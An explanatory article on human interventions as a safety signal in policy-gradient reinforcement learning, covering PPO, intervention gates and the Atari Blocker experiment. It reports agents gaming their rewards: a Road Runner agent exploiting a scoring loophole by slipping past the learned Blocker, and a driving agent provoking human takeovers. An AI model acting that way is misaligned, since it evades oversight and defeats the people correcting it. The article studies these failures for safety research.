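# Human interventions as a safety signal in policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and how their cost is measured

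## Reinforcement learning, policy gradients and human intervention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes its behaviour to make well-rated actions more frequent. When the agent controls real equipment, a person often watches and steps in before a mistake does damage. Some learning algorithms use these interventions as a signal of danger, because each one marks a moment when the person judged that the agent was about to go wrong.

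Suppose a small drone is learning to cross a room full of obstacles. Ten times a second, a neural network on board takes in depth images and other sensor readings and sets the drone's tilt angle to steer it. When the drone drifts towards a pillar, a person nearby with a remote control flips a switch, steers the drone clear, and gives control back to the network. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, trained a drone in this way and had the algorithm treat every use of the switch as a failure.

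Without the person, the drone would learn to avoid pillars by hitting them, probably thousands of times. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately crashed a hobby drone 11,500 times, in 20 indoor environments and over 40 hours of flying, to collect examples of what to avoid. This was practical because the drone's protective hulls were cheap and easy to replace. It would not be practical with a car or a surgical robot.

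Exploration is dangerous because the agent tries actions whose consequences it does not yet know. Common exploration rules pick actions at random or favour untried ones, without regard to harm. An engineer can add a fixed escape routine, such as making a robot helicopter gain height whenever it comes too close to the ground. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Designers are unlikely to foresee everything that could go wrong with an agent that runs a power grid, but a human supervisor can react to dangers they missed.

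### States, rewards and advantages

At each time step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$, a description of its surroundings, and chooses an action $a_t$. For the drone, the state includes the depth image, the velocity and the direction of the goal, and the action is a tilt. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state. If the new state depends only on the current state and action, the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process. (A real sensor reading is only a partial view of the world, but the literature usually writes $s$ for it anyway.)

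The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent acts: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the neural network. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weight of future rewards falls with time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as a crash now.

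Two further quantities describe what the agent can expect. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Their difference is the advantage, which OpenAI's *Part 1*, the start of an introductory course, defines as

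$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than the policy's average from the same state. Suppose a drone has a pillar ahead and slightly to the right. Its policy turns left with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. The expected return is 12 after a left turn and 4 after a right turn. The value of the state is then $0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 4 = 10$, so the left turn has an advantage of $+2$ and the right turn an advantage of $-6$.

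### The policy gradient

Training changes $\theta$ so that the expected return rises. A policy-gradient algorithm estimates the direction in which small changes to $\theta$ raise the expected return fastest, and takes a step that way. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate, which for a batch of $N$ recorded steps is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

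Here $\hat A_t$ is the advantage of the action at step $t$, estimated from data. In practice, the estimate uses values from a second network, the critic. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable in the same state. The product therefore raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, with a stronger effect when the advantage is large. Dividing the sum by $N$ averages over the batch.

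The formula contains no physics of flight, as the derivation in OpenAI's *Part 3* shows. The probability of a whole flight is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. The agent can therefore learn from recorded flights, without a model of the air or the room.

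The total return is also a valid weight, and gives the same gradient on average as the advantage, but with more noise. For supervision, the important point is that each action is judged by the rewards that come after it. If a designer subtracts 5 from the reward at step 50, the return measured from step 40 falls by about 4.5 (with $\gamma = 0.99$), so the actions that led the drone towards the pillar are penalised too.

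### How PPO limits each update

The basic policy-gradient method takes only one step on each batch of data. Schulman and colleagues report that taking many steps on the same batch often leads to destructively large changes in the policy. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), allows several passes over a batch while removing most of the incentive to change the policy by a large amount. Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, call PPO the de facto standard among methods of its type.

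PPO compares the policy under revision, $\pi_\theta$, with the policy that collected the data, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, through the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it as the policy changes. PPO then maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right).$$

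The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer endpoint. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

The drone's right turn, which has an old probability of 0.25 and an advantage of $-6$, illustrates the effect. The last column below shows the recorded step's contribution to the objective.

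| New probability of turning right | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | −4.8 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | −2.4 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | −12.0 | −7.2 | −12.0 |

Lowering the probability from 0.25 to 0.20 improves the objective, but lowering it further to 0.10 brings no additional gain from this step. If the update instead raises the probability to 0.50, clipping does not reduce the loss, and the full 12 counts.

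The clip acts on each recorded step separately, though, so clipping the term for one action doesn't keep another action's ratio inside the interval. Because the left turn has a positive advantage, its term keeps increasing until its probability reaches $1.2 \times 0.75 = 0.90$. The right turn's probability has then fallen to 0.10, which gives a ratio of 0.4, well outside the interval. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* acknowledges that a new policy can still end up too far from the old one. OpenAI's implementation also stops the update once the average distance between the two policies passes a threshold.

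Clipping is still useful for learning. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy earned 0 and the best result 1. The average was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $-0.39$ with no clip or other penalty on large changes, though one very bad task pulled down the second average. But clipping protects only the learning process, since a policy that changes very little in one update can still cause a crash. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping "is not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee".

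### Why PPO needs data from its own recent policy

In each round of PPO, the current policy runs for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once. The algorithm estimates the advantages, updates the policy over a few passes through the batch, discards the batch, and begins again with the new policy. Methods that work like this are on-policy. Off-policy methods keep old experience in a replay buffer and learn from data that other policies generated. Montenegro and colleagues describe the difference as a spectrum, since even PPO's second pass uses data from a slightly different version of the policy.

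PPO discards data because the policy-gradient formula averages over actions that the policy itself chose, in states that it reached by its own choices. In the pillar example, the policy's own data contain three left turns for every right turn, and the advantages average to zero. Data from another pilot who turned right half the time would have an average advantage of $-2$ and would produce a different parameter update. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the mismatch in actions but not for the mismatch in which states appear in the batch.

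A small mismatch does little harm. Montenegro and colleagues give the underlying guarantee that the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus a term that grows with the distance between the old and new policies, so the guarantee weakens as the policies move apart. Importance weighting, which reweights old data by likelihood ratios, has a related problem because the weights can vary wildly when the two policies differ a lot.

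Human intervention complicates the policy-gradient update. The person's action did not come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the probability that the person would choose it is unknown, so the ratio has no correct denominator. After a rescue, the drone may also enter states it would never have reached alone, and the return reflects both the person's actions and the policy's.

### Safety as a limit on expected cost

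Designers can also write safety into the problem as a constraint. In a constrained Markov decision process, the environment returns a cost $c_t$ alongside the reward (say, 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise), and the task is to maximise the expected return $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. The usual method, set out in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), weights the cost by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and solves $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,[J_r(\pi) - \lambda(J_c(\pi) - d)]$. For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, according to *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026). Between policy updates, $\lambda$ rises if the policy broke the limit and falls otherwise,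 so it acts as a self-adjusting penalty. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists oscillation and sensitivity to the step size among the known problems with this adjustment, which also reacts to violations only after they happen. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, point out that such methods eventually produce a safe policy but guarantee nothing about the policies used during training. In a quadrotor experiment in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both the penalty-based and the constrained policies still broke safety limits after training.

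### What counts as an intervention

The proposed action is the one that the agent's policy selected. The executed action is the one that reached the environment. Most of the time they coincide. An intervention is an event in which the supervisor prevents the proposed action from being carried out, or takes control from the agent. If the supervisor then controls the system for one or more consecutive steps, the intervention is a takeover, and the first step of any intervention is its onset. With $g_t = 1$ on steps where the supervisor is in control and $g_t = 0$ elsewhere,

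$$a_t^{\text{executed}} = (1-g_t)\, a_t^{\text{proposed}} + g_t\, a_t^{\text{supervisor}} .$$

The gate is the rule or judgement that sets $g_t$. In the drone scene, a person makes that judgement. *UniIntervene++* (2026) contrasts HG-DAgger, which leaves the gate to the supervisor, with ThriftyDAgger, which sets it by measures of novelty and risk. Both methods learn from human corrections. Wagener and colleagues use a fully automatic gate. It compares the estimated danger of the proposed action with that of a backup policy, which takes over when the proposed action looks too risky by comparison.

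The intervention rate is the share of time steps on which the supervisor is in control, $\sum_t g_t / T$ for a run of $T$ steps. It says nothing about how often the supervisor had to react. For that, *I3L* (2026), a study of robots that move about and handle objects, counts onsets, the steps at which $g_t$ switches from 0 to 1:

$$K = g_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (1-g_{t-1})\, g_t .$$

In a flight of 1,000 steps at ten steps a second, a supervisor might take over once for five seconds or make fifty corrections of a tenth of a second each. The intervention rate is 5% either way, but the onset count is 1 in the first case and 50 in the second, and the second would be much more tiring for the supervisor.

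How much the start of an intervention reveals about danger depends on why the person intervened. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They intervened when the robot seemed to be failing, but also when it made too little progress. An algorithm that treats every intervention as a near-accident will therefore sometimes mistake slow progress for danger. The corrections were also noisy. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of them, according to a reference estimate of each action's long-term value.

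### Two distinctions

Training-time safety is how few harmful events occur while the agent learns under supervision, and deployment safety is how few occur when the trained policy runs without the supervisor. Neither implies the other. A supervisor who catches every mistake can prevent all collisions in training while the agent still steers toward obstacles, and an agent that crashed thousands of times in a simulator may fly well afterwards. Wagener and colleagues criticise some automatic overrides because they keep the agent safe but do not let it learn to be safe. This is a problem if the override relies on something available only during training, as a person's undivided attention usually is.

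The other distinction is between the intervention penalty and supervision cost. The intervention penalty is what the designer subtracts from the agent's reward when it causes an intervention, so that the reward becomes $r_t - b\,g_t$ in the simplest version. Wang and colleagues set $b$ to 5 in simulation. Supervision cost is the burden on the human, measured in watching time, interventions, time at the controls, workload or money. Raising $b$ from 5 to 50 does not immediately increase supervision cost, and may reduce it later if the agent learns to need less help.

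A low total penalty does not mean that supervision took little human time. If a supervisor watches for eight hours without intervening, the agent receives no penalty, but the supervisor has still worked a full day. Schulman and colleagues trained on each of their seven simulated tasks for one million steps. Supervising that many steps at the drone's rate of ten decisions a second would take about 28 hours of continuous watching, even with no interventions.

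## How a supervisor stops or corrects an agent during training

A supervisor can block one of the agent's actions, take over the controls for a while, end the attempt, or pause the machine and put things back in place. Each intervention requires a different reaction speed and gives the learning algorithm different data.

### Vetoing one action

A veto works only if the supervisor sees the proposed action before it takes effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) described such a scheme and tested it on Atari games. At each step, the supervisor sees the state of the game and the agent's proposed action. The supervisor lets safe actions through and replaces catastrophic ones with safe ones. When an action is replaced, the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward the safe action earned. The software records the state, the proposed action and whether the supervisor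 blocked it.

The log must record the proposed action separately from the executed one. If a drone proposes a right turn into a pillar and the supervisor substitutes a left turn, the penalty should apply to the right turn. If the log held only the executed action, the penalty would apply to the left turn, and the drone would learn to avoid turning left.

Somebody also has to choose the substitute, and Saunders and colleagues used a different rule for each game. In Pong, every blocked action became "up", which moved the paddle away from a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent kept its movement but lost its shot. Road Runner had no fixed substitute, so the agent had to choose again until it picked something acceptable. (To prevent a deadlock, the action rated least dangerous always went through.)

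### Taking over for a stretch

A robot that makes ten decisions a second acts too fast for a supervisor to approve each action, so the supervisor watches the robot and takes the controls when something looks wrong. In the simulated tasks of *Q-OIL*, supervisors watched two camera views, one of the whole workspace and one close to the gripper. They took over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the user pushes or pulls in the direction the gripper should move. *Q-OIL* left out rotation to make timely corrections easier.

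During a takeover, only the supervisor's actions reach the environment. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a typical way to record training steps. The method stores steps controlled by the supervisor separately from those controlled by the agent, and saves the state, executed action and next state for each. It doesn't save the actions the agent proposed during the takeover, so the record doesn't show what the agent would have done.

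A clean record must also mark exactly when each takeover starts and ends. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), an operator presses a foot pedal to switch a robot arm and hand between autonomous and human control, and the pedal's position labels every recorded step. The operator steers the robot's fingers with a sensor glove, but the operator's hand is rarely in the same pose as the robot's when a takeover begins. To keep the robot's fingers from jumping, the system starts from the robot's current pose and adds only the glove's movement from then on.

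In *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), the operator can move the robot arm by hand. While the operator holds down a button, the policy pauses and the arm yields to the operator's push. Software converts the force of the push into motion, under the same limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) that apply to the policy. Without these limits, a person could demonstrate movements that the policy cannot reproduce. The system logs the guided motion ten times a second, as often as the policy chooses an action. It applies the limits before storing each action, so the stored action is the one that produced the next state.

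The controller starts each takeover from the arm's measured position at zero speed to reduce the jolt, but this doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the force. Johannsmeier and Narang compared hand guidance with a SpaceMouse on four insertion tasks, including fitting a memory module into a computer board. With the same controller, hand guidance reduced the total amount of intervention by 34% to 64%. However, a single trained operator did all the work and knew which interface was in use. Other people might find the SpaceMouse easier. Three of the four tasks also had only one training run per method.

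### Ending, pausing and resetting

A supervisor who sees that an attempt has failed can end the episode. Neither the agent nor the supervisor can then act on the environment, and the log ends with a marker after which the algorithm assumes no further reward. The effect on learning depends on the rewards that the agent misses. If it earns a point for every step it stays in the air, it misses all the remaining points when the episode ends early. If it loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, ending early prevents further losses, and the agent may learn to fail quickly unless the designer adds a penalty.

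An episode can end in the log while the environment keeps running. In the Space Invaders experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the software ended the episode whenever the agent lost a life, although the game continued.

In a simulator, the supervisor can also let the harmful action happen and step in afterwards, as Saunders points out in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020). Blocking the action may still speed up learning if the catastrophe would end the simulation early or leave it running in a failed state for a long time.

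A pause holds the machine still without giving anyone control. On real robots, people mostly need it to put objects back for the next attempt. *HELP* (2026), a system for training several robots at once, divides the work between two people. A remote operator watches live video and takes over through a virtual-reality headset. A floor operator stands among the robots and can force any of them into takeover mode with a portable keyboard. When a takeover begins, the software deletes the actions the policy had already queued so that they don't run. For a reset, the software locks the robot so that the floor operator can safely rearrange the scene. Because a person makes these changes rather than the agent, the next episode in the log should begin from the restored scene.

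Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of robot learning, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, that human resets keep training going, but only by moving part of the work outside the autonomous system. In the real-robot experiments of *Q-OIL*, the supervisor reset the objects and the robot by hand for every episode, including any that needed no correction, and the intervention rate counts none of this work.

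### Who decides when to intervene

With a human-triggered gate, the supervisor watches continuously and decides when to step in. People can anticipate trouble and adjust to the agent's growing skill, but their timing is hard to interpret. *Q-OIL* compared the robot's actions at the moments of takeover with its actions at other times, using a separately trained estimate of each action's value. The two sets of actions looked about equally good, but in the period before a takeover the robot had usually stopped making progress or lost some of it. An algorithm that penalizes only the last action before an intervention may therefore penalize the wrong one.

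With an agent-triggered gate, the agent asks for help, and the supervisor is free to do something else between requests. The usual trigger is uncertainty. The designer trains several copies of the policy, and the agent asks for help when they disagree. Cai and colleagues show two ways this fails in a driving simulator. The uncertainty measure gave no warning when the car in front suddenly turned right. Later in training, the agent kept asking for help on a curve it could already handle.

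Their own gate learns from the supervisor's corrections. For each state in which the supervisor has acted, a network learns to score the supervisor's action −1 and, if the agent's action differs from it by more than a set amount, to score the agent's action +1. A high score therefore means that the supervisor would probably have corrected the action. The agent asks for help when its proposed action scores above the 95th percentile of scores from its own driving, and takes back control once its proposals are close enough to the supervisor's actions. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions differ from the supervisor's and the scores fall.

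Cai and colleagues gave each method a budget of 2,000 steps of supervisor involvement. Agents trained with the new gate succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 61% for the human-triggered HG-DAgger and 58% for the agent-triggered ThriftyDAgger. The comparison depends on what counts as involvement. For the human-triggered methods, every step the supervisor watched counted, so training stopped after 2,000 steps. For the agent-triggered methods, only steps under the supervisor's control counted, and training with the new gate ran for 7,700 steps. The supervisor was in control for about 1,900 of them, roughly twice as many as with HG-DAgger. The new gate saves effort only if the supervisor can ignore the car for the other 5,800 steps.

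The experiment can't settle this because each simulated supervisor was a neural network that had already learned to drive. Such a network can take over within a single step, but a person who has been doing something else must first work out what is happening.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested help requests with twenty people. Each person supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the robot's identification of objects in photographs. They did this in three ten-minute sessions. In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it sent an alert under fixed rules, for example when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, a learned gate asked for help when it predicted that the robot would stay stuck and that a person's guidance would be useful.

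| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned gate produced fewer interruptions and better results, and participants reported less workload. Several said that alerts helped most when they were focused on the photographs. However, the robot's navigation policy wasn't learning during the study, and a stuck robot is usually just a nuisance. A late alert wasted exploration time, but with a car or a drone it could cause a collision.

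An agent that asks for help is protected only from dangers that its gate detects. Saunders and colleagues argue that such a gate must have no false negatives. When a new kind of catastrophe arises, it must either block the action or make sure that a human is watching. They also suggest a slower method, in which the software holds back any action that might lead to an unfamiliar state until a person has judged it. This suits a chatbot much better than a drone in flight, because a chatbot's reply can wait.

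*UniIntervene++* gives the supervisor's job to a second learning program, which decides when to intervene, chooses the correction and returns control to the robot. A human remains as a backup, so the time saved depends on whether that person still has to watch.

### The Atari experiment

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. People could not feasibly supervise all of the training, because agents of this type may need 100 million frames of a game, which would take a person at least a year to watch. The researchers had people supervise only the beginning, then used the recorded decisions to train a model to take over the supervision.

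Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, it must not lose a life on the first level. The agents in Pong and Road Runner learned with A3C, an older policy-gradient algorithm. The Space Invaders agent used Double DQN, an off-policy method that learns action values.

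Training had three phases:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. Two of the researchers, Saunders and Sastry, did this work.
2. With the game paused, the researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the human would have intervened. They set its threshold low enough to catch every known catastrophe, at the price of some false alarms.
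3. The Blocker replaced the human and the game returned to full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker kept blocking and penalising until the end of training.

Even the first phase needed some help from the researchers. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. The human would have needed an estimated 70 hours to collect examples involving the other two barriers, so the researchers started the agent in the centre or on the right in some games.

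In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. The Blocker reduced deaths fifty-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not eliminate them. This was the second attempt. In the first, which used an earlier Blocker, deaths stayed rare for most of the first 16 million frames and then climbed almost to the level of an agent with no supervision.

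The cause was a loophole in the game's scoring. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the difficult second level. The early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent eventually found another through random exploration. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The scene looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker did not block it. Since the trick earned points, the agent repeated it. A classifier that misclassifies only a few kinds of situation can thus work well for a long time and then fail repeatedly, because the agent is rewarded for returning to those situations.

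The researchers took 20 minutes to check the 20,000 training frames, correct labelling mistakes and retrain the Blocker. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They did not report adding examples of the new trick, so human error in the original labels was probably part of the problem, along with the unfamiliar scene.

### Penalties without blocking

The Blocker both stops the agent and penalises it. To test whether the penalty alone was enough, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that were penalised for catastrophic actions but, after an initial period of human blocking, were no longer prevented from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total score an agent could reach, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. The comparison agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without supervision, but they did not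 stop causing them entirely in any of the three games.

Two explanations were plausible for why the agent still attempted catastrophes in Pong. A3C samples actions from its policy's probabilities, so it might occasionally pick a bad one. Or the network might gradually forget that the action is bad. The researchers tested both explanations on the agent with the Blocker by counting its attempted catastrophes. They removed the randomness by always taking the most probable action, and they stopped learning by setting the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, to zero.

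| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Chance can't be the main cause, because removing the randomness while the agent was still learning made attempts at catastrophic actions more frequent. Stopping the learning reduced these attempts with or without the randomness, which suggests forgetting is the cause. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The test measured only the blocked agent, so the conclusion about the comparison agent is an inference, though a reasonable one, since both learned from penalties for the same actions.

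Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) explain this forgetting in a shorter version of the paper. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, its new experience no longer contains examples of it. Training keeps adjusting the same network for other purposes, and the avoidance gradually weakens until the agent tries the action again and receives another penalty. PPO may have the same problem, since it also discards old data. The Blocker doesn't forget, because its parameters stay fixed after the second phase.

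The evidence from the other two games is weaker. The Space Invaders agent did keep old experience, but its algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could not outweigh the points the agent might earn afterwards. The agent may have kept shooting its barriers because doing so increased its total reward. For Road Runner, the researchers did not run the learning-rate test.

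The blocked Pong agent was still unsafe without the Blocker. It attempted 0.012 catastrophic actions per episode, or about one every 83 games, and only the Blocker prevented the harm.

### When human blocking works

The supervisor needs enough time to react. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds on average to judge one observation. In that time, the drone would have made eight decisions at ten per second and flown 1.6 metres at 2 metres per second. Saunders and colleagues could slow the game down, but this isn't possible with a falling drone. Software tasks can be slowed down, but this may make learning impractically slow. Even the safety driver of a self-driving car can find it difficult to notice a problem in time, according to *Q&A with William Saunders*.

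The supervisor must also be able to recognise the danger, which is often easier than doing the task well. Someone who is bad at Pong can still see that the paddle is about to enter a forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues asked their supervisors to block only actions that would be unacceptable under any circumstances, and to let poor play continue. The *Q-OIL* supervisors also stepped in when progress stalled, so their interventions were a much less specific signal of danger.

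Finally, it must still be possible to avert the harm at the last moment. The researchers call such catastrophes locally avoidable and used only these in their experiments. Losing a point in Pong often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, when the paddle moved too far from where the ball would arrive. To prevent lost points, a supervisor would need to understand the game well and intervene much earlier. In driving, braking at the last moment can avoid hitting a pedestrian, but it won't help after the car has entered an icy bend too fast.

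For a classifier to take over from the human, dangers must also appear early and often enough for the human to collect examples. The rarer catastrophes are, the longer this takes. In all three Atari games, catastrophes were possible from the start. If the important ones occur only on a later level, the human has to keep watching until the agent gets there, or a reliable system has to detect the new situation and alert the human to return.

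## Policy-gradient updates when the supervisor chose some of the actions

PPO computes each update as if the agent's own policy had produced every action in the batch. When a supervisor chooses some of the actions, the data come instead from the mixed policy, the combined behaviour of agent and supervisor. The algorithm can leave out the steps the supervisor controlled, learn from the actions the agent proposed on those steps, or learn from the actions the supervisor took. The right choice depends mostly on what the supervisor was reacting to.

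### When the gate depends only on the state

Suppose the supervisor looks at the drone's situation and takes over with probability $G(s)$. This probability depends on the state but not on the action the network is about to choose. If $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervisor's policy, the executed action follows the mixed policy

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = G(s)\,\pi_{\text{sup}}(a \mid s) + (1-G(s))\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

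Wang and colleagues put $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ into the policy-gradient formula in place of $\pi_\theta$. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the network's parameters, so the supervisor's part disappears when they take the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = K(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad K(s,a) = \frac{(1-G(s))\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s)}.$$

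By Bayes' rule, $K$ is the probability that the agent was in control, given the state and the executed action. It is 0 where the supervisor always takes over and 1 where the supervisor never does. Nobody can compute it exactly, because $G$ and $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ are in the supervisor's head. But the log does record who was in control at each step, so Wang and colleagues replace $K$ with $1-g_t$:

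$$\widehat{\nabla J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (1-g_t)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The factor $1-g_t$ acts as a mask. Steps under the agent's control count in full, and steps under the supervisor's control contribute nothing.

Wang and colleagues warn that this approximation can be far off when $G(s)$ is well away from both 0 and 1, though they found the errors acceptable in practice. These errors affect single steps and cancel on average. In the pillar example, the policy turns left with probability 0.75. If a supervisor takes over on half the passes and always turns left, eight typical passes include four left turns by the supervisor, and three left turns and one right turn by the agent. The exact formula gives each of the seven left turns a weight of 3/7, while the mask gives the agent's three a weight of 1 and the supervisor's four a weight of 0, so the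 left turns have a total weight of 3 either way.

A slightly different derivation shows that this holds in general. It treats "who acted, and how" as a single outcome, so the agent's steps have probability $(1-G)\,\pi_\theta$ and the supervisor's have $G\,\pi_{\text{sup}}$. If neither the takeovers nor the supervisor's actions depend on what the policy proposes, only $\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ on the agent's steps and zero on the supervisor's, so the mask adds noise but no systematic error.

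This also fixes PPO's probability ratio, which had no correct denominator on steps where a person acted. On those steps, the unknown factors $G$ and $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ are the same under the old and new policies, so they cancel and the ratio is 1. On the agent's own steps, $1-G$ also cancels, leaving the usual ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$.

Masking a step removes its action from the update but keeps its reward. The critic still learns from every state, including those under the supervisor's control. The penalty for an intervention still counts against the actions that led up to it, so the agent can learn to stay away from pillars.

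A drone's supervisor nearly satisfies the state-only assumption, because a person holding a remote control sees where the drone is and how it is moving, but not the tilt angle the network will choose next. Wang and colleagues' simulation satisfied it exactly, because the program that triggered takeovers received only the drone's tilt, its velocity and the positions of the ten nearest obstacles.

### When the gate depends on the proposed action

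A supervisor who vetoes single actions does see the proposal, as in the Atari experiments. Let $v(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor rejects action $a$ in state $s$. The overall probability of a veto is then

$$G_\theta(s) = \sum_{a'} v(s,a')\,\pi_\theta(a' \mid s),$$

and it now depends on $\theta$, because a policy that proposes fewer bad actions receives fewer vetoes. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, write the mixed policy for this case, here in the notation above, as

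$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-v(s,a))\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s) + G_\theta(s)\,\pi_{\text{sup}}(a \mid s).$$

An action can reach the environment because the agent proposed it and the supervisor let it through, or because the supervisor rejected something else and substituted it. Taking the gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-v(s,a))\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \pi_{\text{sup}}(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta G_\theta(s).$$

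The last term is new and measures how the chance of a veto changes with the parameters. A vetoed step therefore contributes $\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(s_t)$ to the policy-gradient update. The update makes vetoes rarer if vetoed steps turn out worse than average, and more frequent if they turn out better.

An agent can easily learn to provoke interventions when the supervisor is more skilled than it is and interventions carry no penalty. Li and colleagues describe a car that learns to steer off the road whenever it is near the edge, because this forces the human to take over and drive. A penalty can reverse the sign of the vetoed action's term in the policy gradient, but masking that action removes the term altogether, along with any penalty charged on that step.

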